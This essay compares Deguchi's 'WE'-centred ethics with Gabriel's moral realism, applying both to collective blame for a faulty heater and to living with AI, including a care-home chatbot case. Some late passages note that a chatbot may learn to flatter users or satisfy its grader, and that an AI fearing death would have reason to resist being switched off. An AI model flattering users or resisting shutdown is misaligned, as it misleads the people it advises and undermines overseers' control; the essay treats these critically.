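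Deguchi probably can't rely on proposals alone. He calls totalitarianism an "undisputable" example of a bad "WE" because, he says, most people agree that it is. But many people accepted totalitarian parties in the 1930s, and he presumably doesn't think those parties were good at the time. If softness were only a proposal, a fascist could propose something else. Deguchi seems to need at least one value that holds whatever people think, as moral realists believe some values do.

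Another contributor to the *Open Philosophy* special issue on Deguchi takes a position between the two. He thinks values are nested inside one another and that people create them by engaging with things, but he denies that this leads to relativism. He thinks a society that understands how its values are layered will demand that people make them more universal. This view is closer to Gabriel's title than to the institute's definition, although Gabriel would presumably say that people discover universal values rather than make them.

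### A heater that catches fire

The difference matters when something goes wrong. Suppose a company sells an electric heater that sometimes catches fire. An engineer approved a cheaper thermostat, a tester cut the trials short, a manager took a warning out of the manual and a clerk processed the orders. Several customers are badly burned. None of the four employees wanted this or could have caused it alone.

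By Deguchi's reasoning, the "we" that sold the heater includes the four employees, the owners, the supplier and the thermostat. One advantage of this view is that the clerk can't avoid responsibility by pointing out how little he did, and the manager can't shift it all to the engineer. The company would also have to recall the thermostats, and other citizens would have a reason to ask why the safety rules were so weak.

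But a sale also needs a buyer, so by Deguchi's own test the customers belong to the "WE" that is responsible for their burns. The special-issue contributor raises the same problem with a harsher example, in which a man who beats his wife demands that she take her share of the responsibility. Deguchi says that no member is exempt, so he would have to answer that the victim's share is very light, but the right share is surely zero. He would do better to say that the burned customers may have a duty to warn other people, which they could have without being to blame.

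The guilty can't disappear altogether into the "WE", because everyone in it gets a share of the blame, but the sizes of those shares are less reliable. Suppose two testers both cut the heater's trials short, one because her manager threatened to sack her and the other because he wanted to go home. The effect on the heater is the same. Deguchi says it doesn't matter how autonomous each agent was at the outset, so he has given up the most obvious reason for blaming the second tester more. He can distinguish a tester from a thermostat because only the tester is a moral agent, but this doesn't help him distinguish between the testers, who are both moral agents.

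Kato and colleagues describe how a company might set such weights. They start from Mondragon, a large group of worker-owned cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, which limits its highest pay to six times its lowest. In their version, workers would agree on who is responsible for what. The company would map these responsibilities as a network, calculate how central each worker is to it, and add up the results over time to assess what each has contributed. Nobody would occupy the centre permanently. Whoever best suited the task would move closer to the centre and take on more responsibility.

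A record of that kind would help after a fire, because it would show who had accepted which duties beforehand. But it would depend on what colleagues thought of one another, so a tester who kept raising objections might not score well.

Deguchi has more trouble explaining what makes the harm wrong. If the managers knew about the fires and kept quiet, he can say that they excluded customers by treating them as outsiders whose injuries didn't count. But if the company was open, friendly and merely careless, it burned people without excluding or oppressing anybody. His bicycle example raises the same difficulty. He counts the pedestrian's injury as a bad outcome, but his definition of badness as hardness doesn't explain why.

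A moral realist would say more simply that it is wrong to risk seriously burning people to save money on a part, whatever the company thinks or the country's law allows, and that it was wrong before the first heater caught fire. But moral realism doesn't determine how to divide the blame; it implies at most that some ways of dividing it are correct and others mistaken. Since Gabriel sees a human being as someone who leads a life in light of a view of themselves, he would presumably start from what each employee knew and decided. That would let him distinguish between the two testers, but he would still need something like Deguchi's weights to work out how much each person owes.

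They might also want different remedies. Kato and colleagues list Gabriel's "ethical capitalism" among attempts to revise capitalism, next to those of the economist Joseph Stiglitz and of Edward Freeman, who is known for stakeholder theory. They want to replace capitalism with a system in which the people who work in a company own and run it. The list is one of the few places where Deguchi, here with two co-authors, comments on Gabriel's work in print, and the three classify his proposal but give no argument.

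### Who is allowed to object?

A philosophy that puts "we" before "I" will worry readers who know what twentieth-century governments did in the name of "we". Deguchi shares the worry. He says the "WE" has a "chronic disease" of turning outsiders into enemies, and his whole account of goodness is meant to treat it.

The special-issue contributor doubts that the treatment works. Deguchi makes resisting totalitarianism a moral imperative for every member of the "WE", and the contributor asks whether such an imperative could itself become totalitarian, since it would bind a regime's victims along with everyone else. He also recalls the history of the Japanese word *kyōsei*, "living together", which suggests that a "WE" can become oppressive even when its language sounds gentle. Today people use the word to demand fair treatment for women, minorities and people with disabilities, but in wartime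 people paired it with a word for dying together to make individuals sacrifice themselves for the nation.

The ability to refuse protects a member in that situation. Deguchi's definition of oppression seems to rely on this ability, because he defines an oppressive "WE" as one that imposes its values by suppressing opposition. But it is hard to explain why suppressing opposition is wrong without saying that people should have some control over their own lives, which sounds like the autonomy he has just demoted.

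Deguchi can reply that he rejects only the zero-sum version of autonomy. According to the 2023 chapter, each "I" still has its own body, feelings and will, so there is someone in the "WE" who can say no. This is a good reply, but it would be stronger if he gave that person a right to refuse that didn't depend on the results. As things stand, an objection counts as free only if it softens the "WE", and in a hard "WE" the people who judge whether it does are likely to be the ones who made it hard.

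As a practical safeguard, Kato and colleagues would replace majority votes with consensus, using a method familiar from Occupy Wall Street. Small groups send delegates to a council, and the delegates carry proposals back and forth until everyone can accept one. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but the last person holding out has everyone else waiting for her to give in, which is the kind of peer pressure Deguchi warns about.

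### Who decides what is a moral fact?

Gabriel's universalism carries its own risk, that one culture will mistake its customs for moral facts and impose them on everyone else. Iwauchi thinks new realism worked well until Gabriel extended it to ethics. Its many fields of sense supported democracy by allowing for many ways of existing and knowing, while its realism kept it from becoming relativism. Iwauchi argues that Gabriel falls into dogmatism by adding moral facts, because people from different cultures often lack clear criteria for what counts as a fact. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly complained that Gabriel doesn't explain how anyone knows a moral truth.

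Two families from different countries might disagree about whether adult children must take in their ageing parents, each sure that the moral facts support its view. A realist can correctly point out that disagreement doesn't prove there is no fact, since people disagree about plenty of things that have right answers. But this doesn't help the families, who already agree that there is an answer and lack a way of finding it.

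Gabriel also argues in his book that the most basic moral facts are obvious, and that when people miss them, the cause is usually ideology or propaganda. This is convincing for cruelty to children, but slave-owners also found their position obvious. In the dispute about the parents, each family can accuse the other of being blinded by ideology, and neither accusation shows who is right.

The idea in his 2025 title is more promising. If knowledge of values is an ongoing achievement, no culture needs to have the criteria in advance. People can work them out as they go, much as scientists argued for centuries about what counts as a good experiment. But Gabriel would still need a way to tell moral progress from a mere change of opinion, or from one side wearing the other down.

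In the heater case, such a process can bring nearly everyone to agree that the company did wrong, once doctors report the burns, engineers trace the fault and customers describe what the company told them. But what people learn from this is mostly medicine and engineering. Hardly anyone disputed the moral premise, that people's safety matters more than the price of a thermostat, in the first place. The two families disagree about the moral premise itself, so they could share everything they know about ageing and the cost of care and still disagree. Iwauchi's objection is hardest to answer in cases like theirs.

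## Living with AI: fellowship and moral conversation

Deguchi and Gabriel have each proposed a way for people to live with AI. Deguchi wants people to treat AI as a fellow member of the "WE", while Gabriel wants them to use conversations with AI to become better judges of right and wrong. They developed these proposals separately, although they have presented their ideas on AI at the same event.

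### What people are worth when machines are cleverer

Deguchi calls AI "Oops-it's-here technology" because its makers lack control over it and the public lacks a choice about it. The name also refers to people having to improvise rules for AI before they understand how it works or what counts as misusing it. Deguchi describes his own proposal as one such improvised response.

The danger that concerns Deguchi most is "human unemployment". People have long taken pride in being the most intelligent creatures on earth, and if AI outdoes them, they may lose their self-esteem, their sense of being irreplaceable and their reason for existing. The term refers to this loss rather than to job losses, although he also thinks AI may put many professionals out of work. Deguchi blames a tradition going back to Aristotle, which he calls "capabilism", for basing human worth on what people can do.

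Deguchi replaces it with "incapabilism", the view that people matter because of what they can't do alone. The "I" and the "WE" need each other, and AI can't change this however intelligent it becomes. He therefore calls the resulting self-esteem "singularity-immune". The singularity is the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.

On this view, a person's worth doesn't depend on winning a competition. But a "WE" needs only some "I", so no particular person is irreplaceable. An employer can agree that nobody acts alone and still replace a translator with software. Even if the translator is worth as much as before, she still needs an income to pay her rent.

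Deguchi's other answer comes from the history of measurement. From the mid-nineteenth century, physicists measured quantities such as the speed of light by several methods and kept getting different results. They concluded that every method has an error that can't be detected using that method alone, so they combined as many methods as they could. Deguchi thinks the same holds for minds. People get stuck in their own perspective, while current AI tends to average things out too much. If the two work separately and then compare results, each can expose the other's errors. People would therefore keep an intellectual role even if AI surpassed them, as long as they remained different from it.

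Averaging removes errors only if they fall evenly on both sides of the truth. Language models learn from human writing, so they may share many human errors. The argument also supports using a second kind of intelligence, but it doesn't show that this intelligence has to be human, since two AI systems of different designs might check each other.

### Fellows instead of servants

Deguchi's "AI Best Friend Theory" was a forerunner of the fellowship model. He lectured on it in February 2024, and the lectures are listed in Kyoto University's *“Stop and think” philosophy* (2024). The theory rejects the view of AI as a tool or servant, which Deguchi calls the master-slave model. He takes the terms from Aristotle, who described a slave as a living tool and a tool as a lifeless slave.

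In the master-slave model, people occupy the centre of the "WE" and everything else serves them. Deguchi wants the centre left empty, so that no member can make the others serve its interests one-sidedly. This also rules out AI as the master. The members aren't all equal, though. He arranges them like the rings of a tree, with those who can act morally near the centre and today's AI in the outermost ring, alongside other artefacts and stones.

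Even in that ring, members have a right not to be thrown away without a special reason, such as that they are beyond repair or harmful to use. Owners become temporary keepers, who must pass on or recycle what they no longer need. An AI company could not then retire an old model just because it had a new one to sell.

Under the model, designers must also build AI that refuses to help a user set up a dictatorship or deepen social inequality, and they must protect the user's final say. Deguchi denies that anyone decides alone, but he holds that a person must always be among those who make a decision vital to their own body. People may share the decision with an AI, as they do with relatives and colleagues, unless the AI has brainwashed them or made them dependent on it. He also wants AI to encourage users to ask other people, and he objects to a chatbot that keeps users talking to it until they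 lose interest in everyone else.

These demands are sensible, but they don't depend on the comparison with slavery. Slavery is wrong because of what it does to people who can suffer and want to be free, and Deguchi says that today's AI has no consciousness, pain or feelings. A company could meet all his demands on designers and still regard its chatbot as a tool.

### Machines that could do wrong

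Deguchi's e-person is an AI that behaves as if it were a person. In his 2024 slides, Deguchi accepts that there is no single correct definition of a person, and suggests two features of an e-person, moral agency and fear of its own death.

He uses a health app to illustrate the steps towards an AI that fears death. A simple version recommends meals. A better one can switch to recommending exercise if that would do more for the user's health. A more independent one could decide that health isn't everything, and suggest something risky or refuse to cooperate. The next step is a moral agent, and the last is the AI that fears death.

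To be a moral agent, the e-person has to be able to do wrong and refrain because it is wrong. Otherwise it would be what Deguchi calls a "moral vending machine", which can only do good and so deserves no praise for it. In return, the e-person would have the same rights as a human being, including the rights to own property, vote and stand for election. It would also have the same duties, and could lose rights as a punishment.

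Many people would fear such a machine. Deguchi compares this fear to a slave-owner's fear of revolt and thinks it assumes the master-slave model. But an AI that feared its own death would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, however well they had treated it.

Deguchi argues that anyone who makes an e-person takes on duties like those of a parent whose child will one day be stronger. He would reduce the danger by having people hold back until they can raise it not to mistreat the weak. People have a right to have children, he argues, but not to make artefacts they can't control. This is much stricter than the word "fellowship" suggests. If AI is already developing beyond its makers' control, as "Oops-it's-here" implies, some companies may have no right to build what they are building, though Deguchi doesn't draw that conclusion.

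For now, Deguchi considers AI a passive agent, whose only duty is to be of good use and which depends entirely on people to fulfil it. When a chatbot causes harm, the active duties therefore lie with its designers, owners and users, and he would weight their shares of responsibility as he does after a bicycle accident. He also thinks people can punish the AI by suspending its right not to be thrown away, and that it doesn't have to feel anything for this to count as punishment. But this is hard to distinguish from a product recall, and calling it punishment could help a company suggest it has already dealt with the culprit.

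Whether fellowship requires a mind depends on what fellowship includes. People can avoid throwing things away needlessly whether or not those things have minds. But Deguchi calls the members of a "WE" "co-adventurers", who share the risk that an action will fail, and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice has nothing to lose that matters to it. He also wants the relationship to serve the interests of both sides, and it is unclear what interests a system without feelings has. Fellowship with today's AI therefore consists mostly of rules for how people should act.

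### From an android to a magic mirror

In 2018 a Japanese film crew recorded Gabriel meeting an android built by the engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro. He asked "Can I touch it?" and felt its hand. Gabriel discussed the meeting four years later in *Diverse Cultures, Universal Capacities* (Li and Gabriel 2022). He said that he owed the android some respect because people had projected feelings onto it, as children do with dolls, but that it was inanimate. He also denied that a chess computer plays chess, saying that it models a player much as Google Maps models the Black Forest, and that nobody should confuse the map with the forest. He added that he might be wrong.

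Gabriel was firmer about ethics. He accepted that algorithms judge more consistently than people do, but took this as a sign that algorithms are less ethical. He argued that people's judgement is flawed because they are free, and that there is no ethics without freedom. When Li asked why a humanlike machine couldn't be a moral model, or at least help people see themselves better, he called the idea "dangerously wrong". In another early text, he wrote that AI systems outside their human context are only computers, while people are intelligent in themselves.

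Gabriel now calls AI a "magical mirror" of people's emotional relation to themselves, according to *Che vuoi?*, the Center for Science and Thought's announcement of a discussion in October 2026. This is close to the idea he had dismissed. *The New Ethics of AI*, the summary of a talk by Gabriel (2024), shows an intermediate stage in his thinking. According to the summary, AI may still not be truly intelligent as humans are, but Gabriel proposes building a system to study and improve human moral thinking.

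He went further at a festival in Cologne, on stage with the novelist Daniel Kehlmann. He began with the familiar comparison that pointing at a beach on a map isn't relaxing, but he suspected that thinking was different, and said of AI systems, "These things think." Das Goetheanum's *We Do Not Know* reports that he also quoted the philosopher John Haugeland's line that computers "don't give a damn", but wouldn't conclude from it that they can't think. He and Kehlmann denied that AI is conscious, though they left the question open.

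The new position rests on an argument about language. In a newspaper extract from *Ethische Intelligenz*, Gabriel (2026) gives the example of a couple who are quarrelling over who takes out the rubbish, but also about how they feel. He argues that people who type to a chatbot similarly reveal more about themselves than they realise, and that the system can find patterns in what they reveal. The philosopher Ned Block has called language models "autocomplete functions on steroids". Gabriel thinks this description leaves out the thoughts, feelings and mistakes contained in the patterns.

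Gabriel uses "emotional AI" to mean a system that detects people's feelings in their language and reflects them back, whether or not it has feelings of its own. He connects it to ethics through self-control, because people have to put their feelings into words before they can judge which impulses to follow and which to restrain. An AI that helps them find the words could therefore help them make that judgment. Lüber (2026), in *Does the world even exist?*, calls this an "ethics with AI", as opposed to an ethics *of* AI, and quotes Gabriel's prediction of a machine "incessantly reflecting, correcting and expanding us".

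Gabriel writes that AI systems know people better than all psychotherapists, pastors, neuroscientists and social scientists put together. His evidence, that companies can predict what people will want next, is too weak for so strong a claim. It is possible to predict what someone will do without understanding why, as when a shopkeeper predicts that a man will buy whisky but doesn't understand why he drinks.

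Gabriel can still hold that AI has no ethics of its own, because something can help people think without being good itself. His earlier view of freedom is harder to keep, because if flawed judgement is a sign of freedom, constant correction might make people less free. Perlentaucher's press digest *Markus Gabriel* (2026) reports that he argued in March for an "ethical capitalism" that compels people to do good. In the same interview he said that a well-built mirror would shift freedom, though he called the present one "suboptimal".

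### Where Gabriel sets limits

Most of the limits Gabriel sets apply to the people who make AI. He told the Cologne audience that the outcome depends on which systems people build and who builds them. He also warns that chatbots follow each answer with another offer so that users won't go back to their everyday lives. He writes that touch, eye contact and bodily feeling remain beyond AI, although it can simulate the way people mirror one another's emotions.

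He wants Europe to invest in companies that build ethical AI, and expects less from regulation. He mistakenly says that the European Union passed its AI Act shortly before the boom in language models and that the act doesn't deal with feelings. The EU adopted the act in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and the act prohibits most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in schools.

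*„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“*, Bos's report on a June 2026 discussion in Cologne, has a headline saying that Gabriel wants to leave moral questions to AI. His published argument is more modest. The phil.cologne summary of his book describes AI agents that support people morally. People who left every moral question to an AI would get no practice in judging for themselves. In *Philosoph Markus Gabriel*, an interview with Frank, Gabriel described AI systems as so much more efficient than humans that people can't catch up, but he also discussed where the technology's limits should lie.

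### Together in Lisbon

Two months after the Kyoto Conference, on 26 November 2025, Deguchi and Gabriel discussed AI in public at Lusófona University in Lisbon. In its announcement, Lusófona University (2025) said that Deguchi sees AI systems as parts of social relationships, and that Gabriel wants people to create the conditions for moral innovation alongside AI. It also credited Gabriel with the image of "magic mirrors" that shape society from within.

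In *AI, Ethics and the Social Future Discussed by Contemporary Philosophers*, Castanheira (2025) reports that Gabriel spoke about the need to rethink the foundations of ethics as technology changes, while Deguchi presented AI systems as elements of social networks rather than autonomous entities. Castanheira doesn't describe either man responding to the other. Given their images of AI as a mirror and as a fellow, they could have discussed whether AI shows people themselves or is somebody else.

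### A father who wants to stay at home

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home. He has fallen twice but wants to stay in his flat. She visits every evening after work and is exhausted.

For Deguchi, the decision belongs to a "WE" that includes the daughter, the father, the people who look after him and the chatbot. It is the father's body that would move, so he must be among those with the final say. A chatbot built on the fellowship model would ask the daughter what he had said about moving, and tell her to talk to him if she didn't know. This may be the most useful advice in either proposal, because she left him out of her question.

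The rule about the final say doesn't settle what happens if the father and daughter disagree. The daughter can't be made to go on visiting every evening, so she needs a say too. Deguchi recommends looking for interests they share, which might lead them to try a night carer or a short stay in the home. But if no such compromise works, or the father has dementia and can't follow the discussion, someone still has to decide without guidance from the rule.

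Gabriel would start with the daughter's feelings. She might write mainly about forms and bus times, but in words that suggest guilt. If the chatbot pointed this out, she might realise that she has kept her father at home mostly so that her brother can't reproach her. She could then set that worry aside and think about what would be good for her father. The decision would still be hers and her father's. Feeling better about it wouldn't make it right, since Gabriel thinks moral facts don't depend on anyone's feelings.

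But the chatbot has thousands of her words and none of her father's, so she could come away understanding herself better without understanding him any better. To correct this, the chatbot would have to send her to talk to him, and Gabriel complains that companies design chatbots to keep people talking. He also says that ethical AI needs a working business model, but a company that earns more the longer she stays has a reason not to send her to her father.

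Deguchi's model has a similar weakness. He wants AI to take part in "allogrooming", the mutual care that Japanese macaques show by grooming one another's fur. His human examples include hugs, small talk and conversations in which people affirm and praise one another. He hopes this will calm people before they violate someone's rights, so that society needs less coercion. An exhausted daughter may well need kind words, but if she is about to give up her father's flat without asking him, she needs someone to object.

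The chatbot could also get a fact wrong. Suppose it tells her that a home has a nurse on duty all night, she relies on this, and her father falls there one night with nobody to help him. She could have phoned the home to check, and the company could have built the chatbot to tell her to. Under Deguchi's weighting, she and the company can both bear some responsibility. Gabriel's emphasis on who builds AI also suggests that the company is responsible. Neither philosopher gives a rule for dividing the blame.

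### Nobody can flatter a proof checker

In 2024 Deguchi argued that language models can only summarise what people have written, and that drawing out implications nobody had noticed would be difficult for them, perhaps impossible in principle. This view no longer holds in mathematics, where by late 2026 AI had proved conjectures that had long been open.

These proofs make Deguchi's worry about human self-esteem more pressing and weaken his second answer to it, which was that people would still be needed to catch AI's errors. When a proof is written in a formal language, a program can confirm that each step follows.

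No such program can check whether the father should move. When a company trains a chatbot for conversations like this, a person or another model has to grade the answers, and the chatbot may learn to satisfy the grader instead of helping the user.

The chatbot's advice to the daughter would then depend on what the company rewards. It may learn to tell her what she wants to hear if the company rewards user satisfaction, or it may tell her that she is being unfair to her father if the company rewards frank answers. So a system built to please can correct someone's morals, but its corrections are only as good as the moral understanding of the people who set the grading standard.

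This is a particular problem for Gabriel because he is a moral realist. He holds that approval doesn't make an answer true, so neither the grader's approval nor the daughter's feeling of insight shows that the chatbot was right. An AI that is good at reading her feelings would also be good at flattering her.

She could test it by starting a new conversation and describing the same facts as if she were her father. If the chatbot then supports staying at home as warmly as it supported moving him, it has probably been agreeing with whoever was asking. If it gives the same advice both times, the advice could still be wrong, but she would have less reason to suspect flattery.
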